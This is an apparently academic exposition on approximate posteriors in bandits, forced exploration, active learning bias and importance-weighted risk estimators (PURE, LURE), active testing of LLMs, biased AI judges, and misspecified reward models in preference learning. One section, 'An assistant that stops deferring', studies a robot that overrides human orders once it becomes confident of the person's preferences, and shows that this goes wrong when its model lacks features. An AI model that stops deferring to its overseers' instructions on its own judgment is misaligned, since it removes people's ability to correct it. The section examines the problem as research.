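Theorem 2 of Phan and colleagues covers every α below 1. In their construction, the approximation assigns zero probability to arm 1 being better, so the system picks arm 2 in every round. At α = 0, the divergence is ln(1/z), where z is the exact probability that arm 2 is better. If z is 0.9, the divergence is only 0.105 nats.

The theorem assumes that, under the prior, arm 2's average reward is independent of the gap between the arms, so learning about arm 2 gives no information about which arm is better. Since the system only ever tries arm 2, z stays at 0.9, the error stays at 0.105 nats, and regret is linear. Without the independence assumption, one would expect the error to grow as data arrive and the exact posterior moves towards arm 1.

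This assumption is strong. In the two-armed example, the prior treats the arms as independent, so a disappointing result from arm 2 does make arm 1 more likely to be the better arm. The narrow approximation would also eventually try arm 1, after about 260 rounds on average. The theorem describes a worse case, in which even perfect inference from the collected data would never reveal the mistake.

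### Restoring learning with forced exploration

For α at or below 0, Phan and colleagues found a simple remedy. In round t, the system picks an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t, and otherwise uses the approximate posterior as before. p_t must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. Regret is then sublinear for any number of arms and any constant limit on the error, however large (their Theorem 3).

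The schedule p_t = 1/t meets both conditions. Its sum exceeds 5 after 100 rounds and 14 after a million, and it grows without limit, so the system tries every arm infinitely often. With 1/t², the sum would never exceed 1.65, and the system might stop exploring before it had tried the better arm.

The proof first uses Daniel Russo's result that the exact posterior concentrates on the best arm if the system tries every arm infinitely often, whereas an arm it tries only finitely often keeps some probability of being the best. Next, a limit on the error at α ≤ 0 forces the approximation to concentrate on the best arm as well, because any fixed probability on a wrong arm would make the divergence grow without bound as the exact probability of that arm goes to zero. Finally, because p_t shrinks to zero, the random choices make up a vanishing share of all rounds, so the regret they add is also sublinear.

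The theorem gives no rate, and this can happen slowly. If the limit is 2 nats at α = 0 and the exact posterior gives the wrong arm a probability of one in a million, the approximation may still pick that arm about 18% of the time. The theorem also requires a correct model and a prior that doesn't exclude the truth.

In simulations, the remedy lowered the regret of the narrow approximation and of a two-member ensemble on the two-armed problem. It also helped mean-field variational inference and a five-member ensemble on a problem with 50 arms and correlated rewards. The random choices made up about 250 of the 3,000 rounds on that larger problem.

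### Why it cannot help a posterior that is too wide

Forced exploration supplies missing data, but an approximation that explores too much doesn't lack data, so more random choices only add to the loss. In Theorem 1, the exact posterior probability that arm 1 is better may already be close to 1, yet the approximation still gives arm 2 a fixed share of probability. Limiting the error at α > 0 doesn't prevent this.

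Phan and colleagues showed the difference by separating the choice of arms from the data that those choices produce. They first let exact Thompson sampling collect the data and measured the regret of choosing from a wide approximation to the resulting posterior. Regret was hardly different from when the approximation also collected the data. They then let the wide approximation collect the data and exact sampling make the choices, and regret was as low as with exact sampling throughout. The wide approximation's high regret therefore came from its own choices, since the data it collected were good.

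The narrow approximation gave the opposite results. Its regret fell a great deal when it used data from exact sampling, and exact sampling did about as badly as the narrow approximation when it used the narrow approximation's data. The ensembles and mean-field inference showed the same pattern. Exact inference couldn't make up for the missing data, just as the statistician couldn't when analysing the delivery robot's answers.

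### Limiting both kinds of error

Later work showed that Thompson sampling doesn't need forced exploration if the approximation meets a stricter condition. In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) argue that the remedy of Phan and colleagues works mostly because of its random choices rather than Thompson sampling. They studied a related rule, which picks the arm whose posterior has the highest upper quantile. They proved that its regret is sublinear if the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays below a constant in both directions, and that limiting it in only one direction isn't enough.

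*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) extends the idea to Thompson sampling in problems where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Its result requires limits on two α-divergences, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0, so that the approximation can't drop likely possibilities or add very unlikely ones. Regret then grows at the same rate as with the exact posterior, and only the constants in the bound get worse.

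Those constants can matter a great deal. Part of the bound depends on how often a draw for an option is at least one standard deviation above its estimate, where the standard deviation comes from the posterior that the theorem treats as exact. This probability is 16% for a Gaussian, but 0.08% if the approximation has a tenth of the variance, which makes that part of the bound about 200 times larger. The approximation still satisfies the theorem's condition, so the rate is guaranteed, but a person who answers a few dozen questions would see little benefit from the guarantee.

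In the experiments, an approximation that ignored correlations had about as little regret as the exact method. But each round offered ten new options with random features, so even a system that explored badly would have gathered varied data. A preference system that searches a fixed pool for the kind of question it scores highest doesn't get this variety automatically.

### What carries over to preference queries

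Theorem 2 transfers most directly because it concerns the data, not the reward. The delivery robot that overlooked quiet can meet the same conditions. If users who want quiet and users who want speed answer the table question the same way, the exact posterior ends up 50:50 between the two, while the robot is certain that the user wants speed. The error at α = 0 is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many table questions the robot asks.

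A uniformly narrow posterior changes which arms Thompson sampling picks, because the spread of its random draws depends on the variance. An EIG rule doesn't draw at random, so with numerical answers it can still select the right questions, and the main harm is that it stops early.

Most of the harm that too much exploration causes in bandit problems doesn't carry over to preference learning. A bandit system loses reward each time it picks a worse arm, but a preference system wastes only one question when it asks about something it has already learned. A posterior that is too wide wastes the person's time on unnecessary questions, as in the 49-question row of the first table, but the system still learns.

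Forced exploration carries over only in part, because its guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited rounds. With p_t = 1/t, about 4.7 of the 60 questions in Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments would be random. The chance that at least one of these touched the neglected matter would be 38% if a tenth of the pairs in the pool were relevant to it, and 5% if only one in a hundred were. A system that can ask only a few questions would need a much higher rate of random ones. Random questions also help protect against a wrong model.

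The approximation must also respond to the answers. If the robot randomly chooses to ask about the louder motor, and the user says "no" twice, the exact probability of quiet rises from 50% to 98.8%. A robot that has permanently set the probability of quiet to zero remains certain of speed, and its error jumps to 4.4 nats. Further answers would increase the error without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to this robot. The new answers would still help someone who later analysed the record with a better method.

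Forced exploration doesn't prevent an early stop either, since random questions can't help once the session is over. The stopping rule needs its own safeguard, such as a minimum number of questions.

### An assistant that stops deferring

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which a robot becomes too sure of a person's preferences and stops following orders. The person sometimes gives a bad order by mistake. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does what its estimate favours, even if that differs from the latest order. If the robot has the right model and computes the posterior mean, this serves the person at least as well on average as obeying every order. As the estimate improves, the robot obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

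When the robot's model lacked some features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still learned what the person wanted. The cause is misspecification, which a more accurate posterior wouldn't fix. Using the maximum likelihood estimate as an approximation, instead of the posterior mean, helped. A robot that did this was at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot of this kind, and its actions didn't change if it assumed the wrong level of human error.

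This robot keeps receiving orders after it stops obeying them, unlike a system that stops asking questions. Its mistake persists because orders can't teach it about a feature its model can't represent.

Milli and colleagues had the robot obey every order during a trial period of ten orders, while it checked how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to the same action. With the right features, this should nearly always happen. If the rate was low, the robot concluded that features were missing and kept obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

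The check relies on a special property of the maximum likelihood estimate, so it wouldn't generally detect a posterior that is too narrow. The trial period is easier to copy, by requiring a minimum number of questions before the stopping rule takes effect. In the example with one reward weight, a minimum of ten questions would reduce the exact standard deviation at the end of the session from 0.58 to 0.30, even if the system still understated its variance tenfold.

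## Statistical bias in self-chosen data and how to correct it

A minimum number of questions keeps a session from ending too soon, but the system still chooses most of them, so the answers are not representative. This does no harm if the developer computes the exact posterior under a correct model, but it biases the average loss that most developers minimise when training a reward model. Farquhar and colleagues checked the 15 most-cited papers that cite a 2017 study of active learning on images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

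### Three averages of the loss

A loss measures how badly a model predicted one answer. For preference queries it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the option the person picked. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

The population risk, r, is the expected loss over all the comparisons the model might meet, with common comparisons counting for more than rare ones. Nobody can compute it, so people estimate it from a pool of N candidates. The pool risk is the average loss over the whole pool:

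R_pool = (1/N) Σ Lₙ

If the pool is a random sample from the population, and nobody has fitted the model to it, the pool risk equals r on average. But computing it takes an answer to every candidate question. A system that has asked only M of the N questions can compute the plain average over those M:

R_plain = (1/M) Σ L_{i_m}

Here i_m is the candidate the system chose in round m. If the system had chosen at random, the plain average would also be unbiased. The pairs that an EIG rule favours tend to have high losses, so the plain average is usually too high. This error is called active learning bias, and it doesn't fade as the dataset grows if the system keeps querying the same fraction of the pool. Training a model on the plain average also optimises the wrong objective, which matters most when no parameter setting fits all the answers.

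### Why ordinary importance weights fail

The usual remedy for unequal sampling is importance weighting, which weights each loss in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing its data point. The proposal distribution gives the probability q_m(i) that the system picks candidate i in round m from those it hasn't asked about yet. The weight is 1/(N q_m(i)).

Weighting the losses gives an unbiased estimate in the first round. The system draws candidate i with probability q₁(i), and that candidate contributes Lᵢ / (N q₁(i)), so the probabilities cancel and the expected contribution is the pool risk. In the second round the system can't draw the first candidate again, so the same calculation gives the pool risk minus that candidate's share. Each later round leaves out more, so the expected weighted average is too low.

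Farquhar and colleagues repaired this with what they call the plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE. For each round it computes

a_m = L_{i_m} / (N q_m(i_m)) + (1/N) Σ_{t<m} L_{i_t}

The first part estimates what the remaining candidates contribute to the pool risk. The second part adds the contribution of the earlier ones, which is already known exactly. Each a_m therefore equals the pool risk on average, and PURE is the mean of all M values.

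PURE has an odd side effect, which is that early answers count for more than late ones. If a system draws 100 questions from 1,000 completely at random, every answer ought to have a weight of 1, but PURE gives the first a weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901. The levelled version, LURE, removes this imbalance by giving later rounds more influence when it averages the a_m. Written in terms of the losses, it is

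R_LURE = (1/M) Σ v_m L_{i_m}

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m(i_m)) − 1]

There are N − m + 1 candidates left in round m, so (N − m + 1) q_m is the ratio of the chosen candidate's actual probability to its probability under a uniform draw. The weight is 1 if the two probabilities are equal, above 1 if the system was less likely to pick the candidate than a uniform draw would be, and below 1 if it was more likely. Once the system has asked every question, all the weights are 1 and LURE equals the pool risk.

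Both estimators are unbiased, and LURE has lower variance under a mild condition on the proposal. Both require every remaining candidate to have a non-zero probability of being selected. That probability must also stay above some fixed fraction of 1/N to guarantee that the estimates converge as the dataset grows.

The usual EIG rule breaks this requirement because it gives every candidate except the top-scoring one zero probability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either drawing candidates with probabilities that rise with their scores, or still taking the top candidate but adding forced exploration. In either case, the system has to store q_m with each answer because the weights depend on it.

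### A pool of three questions

For example, suppose a pool has three candidates, A, B and C, with model losses of 1, 1 and 4, so the pool risk is 2. The system draws two candidates without replacement. Its first-draw probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and for the second draw it rescales the remaining two probabilities to sum to 1.

| Order drawn | Probability | Plain average | LURE weights | LURE estimate |
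|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/12 | 1 | 1.17 and 1.50 | 1.33 |
| B, A | 1/12 | 1 | 1.17 and 1.50 | 1.33 |
| A, C | 1/6 | 2.5 | 1.17 and 0.75 | 2.08 |
| B, C | 1/6 | 2.5 | 1.17 and 0.75 | 2.08 |
| C, A | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.83 and 1.00 | 2.17 |
| C, B | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.83 and 1.00 | 2.17 |

The plain average is 1 with probability 1/6 and 2.5 with probability 5/6, so its expectation is 2.25. LURE's expectation is 1.33/6 + 2.08/3 + 2.17/2, which is exactly 2 before rounding. Ordinary importance weights would give 1.58.

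The correction also makes the estimate less variable. LURE has a standard deviation of 0.30 here, compared with 0.37 for PURE and 0.71 for the plain average of two candidates drawn uniformly. The system does better than uniform sampling because it selects C, the candidate that matters most to the total, more often.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that with the best possible proposal, whose probabilities are proportional to the losses, LURE and PURE equal the pool risk in every run. In this example, the first-draw probabilities would be 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and all six orders would give exactly 2. No system can use this proposal, because it would need to know the losses before querying the labels, but a good proposal should approximate it.

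Expected information gain (EIG) can be low where the loss is high. A comparison between two identical options has an EIG of zero, but even a reward model that correctly predicts 50:50 has a log loss of 0.69 on it. A proposal proportional to EIG would therefore almost never draw near-ties, even with an exact posterior, though near-ties may account for much of the risk.

### What a wrong posterior does to the weights

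The proposal comes from the approximate posterior. A bad posterior leaves LURE unbiased as long as every candidate keeps some probability, but it can make the estimate useless in any single run. Suppose the posterior is wrongly confident about C, so the proposal gives C a first-draw probability of only 0.01. In 97% of runs, C is never drawn and the estimated risk is 0.67, which is below the smallest loss in the pool. In the other 3%, C is drawn, its loss is multiplied by a weight of 17 or 25, and the estimate is 35 or 51. The average over many runs is still 2.

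| First-draw probabilities of A, B and C | LURE estimates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 (proportional to loss) | Always 2 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.33 to 2.17 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 each (uniform) | 1 or 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.67 in 97% of runs, otherwise 35 or 51 | 7.7 |
| The row above, mixed half and half with uniform | 0.79 in 61% of runs, otherwise 3.4 or 4.3 | 1.5 |
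| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Always 0.67 | 0 |

In the last row, C has no chance of selection. LURE then underestimates the pool risk by the ignored candidates' share, here 4/3, and no weight can correct for a loss that the system never observes. This case is hard to tell from the 0.01 case using data from one run, because both usually produce the same two answers and the same estimate.

Ensembles whose members agree too readily are likely to cause this problem. The five reward models that all wrongly favoured the longer summary have an expected loss of 2.7 on that question, about four times the loss from guessing. A good proposal would therefore draw the question often, but one proportional to the models' estimated EIG would never draw it.

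Forced exploration, which makes a share ε of every proposal uniform, limits the variance because no weight can then exceed 1/ε. In the table, making half of the proposal uniform reduces the standard deviation from 7.7 to 1.5, which is still about twice what uniform sampling alone would give.

### When correcting the training loss helps

Minimising LURE instead of the plain average should produce a better model, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it does for linear regression. They fitted a straight line to curved data, choosing points with a rule that favoured unusual ones. These points pulled the unweighted fit away from the line that best fitted the whole pool, but the weighted fit was close to that line after only a few points.

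They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST handwritten digits, modified to have unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The system sampled images with probabilities that rose with EIG. LURE removed the bias from risk estimates for a fixed network, with similar or lower variance than the plain average. Yet networks trained with LURE had slightly higher test losses and somewhat lower accuracy than those trained on the plain average. Results were similar or no better for pictures of clothing, Monte Carlo dropout and a balanced version of the digits.

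Their explanation involves a second bias. A trained model fits its own training data better than new data, so its training loss understates its true risk. They call this overfitting bias and measure it as

B_OFB = r − R_LURE(θ*)

where θ* is the trained parameter setting and LURE uses the training data. Active learning bias usually has the opposite sign, because the system picks hard cases, which make the loss look too high. In linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with active learning bias, so removing the latter helped. On MNIST the two were of similar size, and removing one left the other without its counterweight. On the clothing images, overfitting bias was much larger, so the correction made little difference. On this account, choosing hard examples acts as an accidental form of regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its data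 too closely.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using depth uncertainty networks, which overfit less. A depth uncertainty network treats its number of layers as unknown and averages over the possible depths. It favours shallower, simpler networks at first and shifts to deeper ones as data arrive. The posterior over depth is tractable, unlike one over weights.

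On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, these networks overfitted less than Monte Carlo dropout. Murray and colleagues report that active learning bias was much larger than overfitting bias on at least some of the datasets, although they state the reverse in one sentence of the paper. By the earlier account, training with LURE should have helped on those datasets, but it made no visible difference to the test loss.

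They suggest that variance explains both sets of results. Prediction error comes partly from bias and partly from variance, which is how much the trained model would change with a different sample. Weights reduce bias but increase variance, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate training. Linear models need little data to fit, so the weights add little variance. They also object that the earlier paper computed overfitting bias on training data, which makes it hard to compare with active learning bias. In their view, overfitting is part of variance, which always adds to the error and can't cancel a bias.

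The linear result is also less clear-cut because the experiments used different proposal settings. Murray and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues' setting for the linear experiment made the proposal nearly deterministic. This strains the assumption that every candidate has a real chance of selection.

The variance account seems statistically more convincing, but it is a hypothesis that fits the results, and the two papers agree on what developers should expect. A robot's reward model with a handful of parameters resembles the linear case, so correction may well improve it. For large neural reward models, neither paper gives a reason to expect the corrective weights to improve training. Farquhar and colleagues also cite work by Byrd and Lipton that questions the value of importance weights in deep learning generally. Weights have little effect on a network flexible enough to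 fit every training answer, since a loss of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

### Reusing the answers for another model

The case for correction is stronger when someone uses the answers to measure a model or to choose between models. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes an early scheme that combines random selection with weights so that its data can support such comparisons. The learner sees unlabelled items one at a time in an endless stream. In round t it asks for the label with probability p_t and, if it asks, stores the label with weight 1/p_t. The learner never needs to see an item again, so ordinary importance weights are enough. The weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of each model's true risk, and the learner picks the model with the lowest estimate.

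If p_t never falls below some p_min, the learner converges on the best model available, even if none is perfect. It may need up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. This factor is 200 when p_min is 0.1, so the convergence guarantee alone is little evidence that the learner uses labels efficiently.

Their main algorithm does much better by setting p_t from disagreement. It keeps the models whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest, and sets p_t to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new item. If all the remaining models would have the same loss whatever the label, p_t is zero. Skipping the label is then safe because it couldn't have changed the comparison among those models, and the cutoff for keeping models is loose enough that the best one remains with high probability.

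An ensemble also measures disagreement, but it consists of a few fitted models, and the best model may not be among them or resemble them. Zero disagreement in an ensemble therefore doesn't have the same justification. Listing all the surviving models is impractical for neural networks. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) later gave an algorithm that doesn't need the list.

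If the selection probabilities are stored, a different team can correct for the selection years later, even if it trains another kind of model. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that when a learner selects at random with known probabilities, the bias in its selection is known exactly. Weighting each example by the inverse of its selection probability removes the bias for any model, but it keeps the variance low only for models with high losses on the same inputs as the model that selected the data.

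Suppose a second reward model has losses of 4, 1 and 1 on the three candidates, so its loss is highest on A instead of C. If the system drew its data with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, LURE still averages exactly 2 for this model, while the plain average comes to 1.875. But LURE's standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.95, above the 0.71 from uniform sampling. A team that expects others to reuse its answers would benefit from making a larger share of its proposal uniform than its own model needs.

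### Active testing

Overfitting is no longer a complication when the model under test stays fixed. Farquhar and colleagues recommended LURE for evaluating such models, and Jannik Kossen and colleagues developed the idea in *Active Testing* (2021). Their method uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the answers people would give, and uses these predictions to estimate the loss of the model under test on every candidate. It then draws each candidate with probability proportional to its estimated loss and applies LURE to the answers collected.

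Early versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each label, which took too much compute for language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead used a language model as a fixed surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt. They tested Llama 2 models on four text classification tasks, with surrogates of 7 and 70 billion parameters. The error in the estimated risk was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling across tasks, models and budgets. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked even for a target model ten times its size.

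Active testing did badly in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the test of a model of the same size on film reviews. Wrong labels ruined the estimates, and 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses were mislabeled. A confident surrogate gives such items a tiny chance of being selected, so when one is selected, its large loss also gets a large weight. Removing the high-loss items solved the problem. Preference data carry the same risk, because people sometimes pick the option they like less. When they do, the estimate can be far off even if the surrogate is right about what they prefer.

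Berrada and colleagues also proposed estimating a test's error from a single run by resampling the weighted losses. Intervals meant to contain the true error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time for most runs once they had 100 or more labels. But resampling can only reuse losses already observed in the run. In the three-candidate example with C at 0.01, the estimated error would be small in 97% of runs, because the weighted losses of A and B are both small.

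A later test on harder tasks was less favourable to LURE. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that write out full answers, and it didn't beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The paper first attributed this to the uncertainty measure, which counted two phrasings of the same answer as different. LURE still failed with a measure based on meaning. The surrogate was often confident where the target was uncertain, and the weights magnified these mismatches.

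Instead of weighting questions individually, their method sorts them into five groups by the surrogate's uncertainty, decides how many to draw from each group, and samples uniformly within it, so one misjudged question can't acquire a huge weight of its own. The formula for the group sizes adds 0.75 to a term between 0 and 0.5. Apart from rounding, a question in the most favoured group is therefore at most 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times as likely to be drawn as one in the least favoured.

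With 70 labels, Liu and colleagues' method had a mean squared error up to 28% lower than uniform sampling, and it needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision. They also compared it with the ideal division of labels among the same groups, which requires knowing in advance how much the target's losses vary within each group. On one benchmark, the mean squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's with their method and 82.8% with the ideal division.

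Another way to steady the estimate is to reduce the losses that the weights multiply. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add predictions from a cheap model for the entire pool. Write Gᵢ for the loss the target would have if the cheap model's answer to candidate i were correct, and G_pool for the average of these losses. Their estimator is

(1/M) Σ v_m [L_{i_m} − λ (G_{i_m} − G_pool)]

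The subtracted term averages to zero under LURE weighting, so for any fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased however poor the surrogate model is. If the LURE estimates computed from the real and surrogate losses have a correlation of 0.8, the best λ removes 64% of the variance. A badly chosen λ increases the variance. The method also mixes its proposal distribution with a uniform one. In tests on tabular regression and image classification, it estimated risk better than earlier methods. For preference queries, an AI judge could serve as the surrogate.

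### Active statistical inference and safer sampling

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the same principle to estimate facts about a population, such as the share of people who prefer one policy. They have a model f that predicts each person's answer Y from known characteristics X. The method asks person i with probability π(Xᵢ) and estimates the average answer as

(1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ξᵢ / π(Xᵢ)]

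where ξᵢ is 1 if person i was asked and 0 otherwise. The model's prediction stands in for everyone, and the weighted errors of those who answered correct it. The estimate is unbiased for any model, and its variance is

(1/n) [Var(Y) + E[(Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1)]]

For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error. This resembles the loss-proportional proposal for LURE. In one comparison, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical estimation without a model.

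The second term in the variance can become large when the model is confident but wrong. If the model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer for 1% of people but is so confident about them that each is queried with probability 0.001, they contribute 0.01 × 999, or about 10, while Var(Y) can't exceed 0.25. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing π with a uniform rule. If the budget covers a tenth of the population, a half-and-half mixture raises the probability for these people to about 0.05 and reduces their contribution to 0.19.

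A fixed mixture of active and uniform sampling wastes labels when the uncertainty estimates are good and may protect too little when they are bad. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses the data to choose the balance. The method first collects some labels to estimate how large the model's errors are. It then considers a range of rules between active and uniform sampling and picks the one with the lowest worst-case variance, assuming that the error estimates may be wrong by up to a certain amount.

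One test of the robust method used a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. With a model trained on little data, active sampling gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling with the same number of labels, and the robust method did better than both. Another test used the confidence scores GPT-4o gave its own labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation in texts. These scores were often too high, which made active sampling unstable, but the robust method was essentially never worse than either alternative.

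The guarantee behind this result holds for large samples and depends on good error estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to how much misjudgement it allows for. If that allowance is badly chosen, the sampling rule may be too close to uniform or too far from it.

### Corrections for preference data

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights to train reward models for language models. The weights correct for the difference between the training data and the data on which the reward model will be used. Each example's weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. A developer can raise the weights to a power η between 0 and 1, which limits variance but brings back some bias. With η = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10. The method doesn't address query selection, but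 developers could flatten weights from an active proposal in the same way.

Selection causes a further problem when an AI judge supplies some of the answers. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors that cancel in a random sample may no longer cancel when a query rule picks the pairs. For example, a judge might choose the longer response 10 percentage points more often than people do on factual prompts and 10 points less often on creative ones. These errors cancel in an even mixture, but if the query rule takes 80% of its pairs from factual prompts, the judge overstates people's preference for longer responses by 6 points on average. Checking the judge against people on a random sample beforehand wouldn't reveal this bias.

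Their remedy changes which pairs the system selects. It models people's reward and the judge's deviation from it together, and counts only the information about the reward that remains after allowing for the deviation. With one unknown of each kind, this is

I_eff = A − C²/D

where A is the apparent information about the reward, D is the information about the judge's deviation, and C measures how far the two are entangled. A set of comparisons with A = 10, D = 10 and C = 9 looks very informative but has an I_eff of only 1.9, because the judge's bias could explain most of the answers equally well. A set with A = 6, D = 10 and C = 1 has an I_eff of 5.9 and is the better choice. The method also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change a language model's behaviour.

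Du and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human judgements between chatbot responses, with 17 AI judges and 15 budgets. They compared it with a design that ignored the judge's bias when selecting pairs but used the same estimator. Their method lowered the average regret, a measure of how much worse the resulting behaviour was, by 29.1%. The gain tended to be larger where the judge's bias and the reward were harder to separate. The method relies on a description of the judge's biases learned from earlier data, and they show that errors in this description can make the adjusted design worse than the one it was meant to improve.

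## What is learned when no available reward model is right

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how the answers arise, as when it describes an AI judge's biases inaccurately. Correction weights can make the collected answers represent the whole pool, but the system must still choose among reward models that are all wrong. Which one it chooses depends on the questions it asked.

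### The least bad model for the questions asked

Suppose the delivery robot's user mostly wants quiet, but the robot considers only two reward models, speed and furniture. It can ask the user two questions, each a choice between a fast route past the table and a slow route that stays clear of it. In the first question, the fast route is tiled, which makes the wheels loud, and the slow route is carpeted. In the second, the floors are swapped. For both questions, the speed model gives a 0.9 probability that the user picks the fast route, and the furniture model gives 0.1. The user picks the carpeted route 90% of the time.

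Each answer multiplies or divides the odds of furniture over speed by nine. If the robot asks 100 questions, 60 with the tiled fast route and 40 with the carpeted one, the user picks the slow route 58 times on average and the fast route 42 times. That lead of 16 makes the odds 9¹⁶ to 1 in favour of furniture. If the robot had asked 40 tiled and 60 carpeted questions instead, it would be just as certain of speed. The two questions always have the same expected information gain (EIG), because both models make the same predictions for both, so the robot's conclusion could depend on how its query rule breaks ties.

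The general rule follows from how the posterior grows. The log odds between two parameter settings are the prior log odds plus one term for each answer. Over many answers, these terms add up in favour of whichever setting predicts better on average. The posterior therefore settles on the θ that minimises

Σ π(Q) × KL( true answer probabilities for Q ‖ model's answer probabilities for Q under θ )

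where π(Q) is the share of questions that were Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one setting is exactly right, its divergence is zero for every question and it wins whatever the shares are, provided the questions can tell it apart from the others. If every setting is wrong, the shares decide which one has the lowest total. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved the matching result for reward models trained by minimising average Bradley–Terry loss. The fitted model is the one closest to the person's actual choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it.

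### A straight line fitted to a curve

The effect is easiest to calculate when the person answers with a number. Suppose an outcome has one feature x between 0 and 1 and a true score of x², which the person reports with some noise. The system models the score as wx, a straight line through the origin, and has to learn the slope w, but no slope gives the right score for every x.

With many answers, least squares gives a slope of the average of x³ divided by the average of x², where both averages are over the questions asked. For questions spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the slope is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. The mean squared error over the whole range is 0.0125, the lowest possible for any line through the origin.

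A system that chooses questions to maximize expected information gain (EIG) asks at x = 1 every time. If v is the current variance of the slope and σ² is the noise variance, the EIG of asking at x is ½ ln(1 + x²v/σ²), which is largest at x = 1 for any v. The system learns a slope of 1, so its predictions are exactly right at x = 1 and too high everywhere between 0 and 1. The mean squared error is 0.033, nearly three times as large as when the questions are spread out.

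| Where the system asks | Slope learned | Mean squared error from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| Half at x = 1, half uniformly | 0.94 | 0.024 |
| Only at x = 1 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Only at x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.033 |

More data only make the system more confident in the wrong slope. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then after 100 answers at x = 1 the posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the best slope, 0.75, is 25 standard deviations from the posterior mean. The system can't discover the problem by checking how well its model fits, because at x = 1 the model fits perfectly.

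Asking half the questions at random removes less than half of the extra error, since answers at x = 1 have more influence on the slope than answers near zero. Correction weights would bring the slope back to 0.75 when half the questions are random. They don't work for the system that asks only at x = 1, because it has no other answers to weight.

### When adaptive questions lose to random ones

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, ran larger simulations of the same problem. They generated data from quadratic curves over the range 0 to 100, with a noise standard deviation of 100, and fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, they chose 100 questions either by EIG or at random, then measured log loss on new points drawn uniformly from the same range.

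For the quadratic and cubic models, which can both represent the truth, the chosen questions lowered the loss faster than random ones, but both methods ended at the same loss. For the linear model, the chosen questions led to a higher final loss than random ones.

They measured misspecification as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the best-fitting model's. The further the truth was from a line, the larger the bias, even though the system asked the same lopsided series of questions each time. In linear regression with constant noise, EIG depends on which questions the system has asked and not on the answers, so the system chooses the same questions however wrong its model is. They had expected a worse model to do harm by picking worse questions, but this can't explain the larger bias.

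### What assuming noisier answers does

Sloman and colleagues then had the learner assume a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100. The gap between chosen and random questions almost disappeared.

The assumed noise level changes both which questions the learner asks and how it interprets the answers. One experiment separated these effects by keeping the questions that a learner assuming a noise level of 100 would have asked and changing only the noise level used in fitting. The bias fell by almost as much as when the questions changed too, so better questions were not the main reason for the drop.

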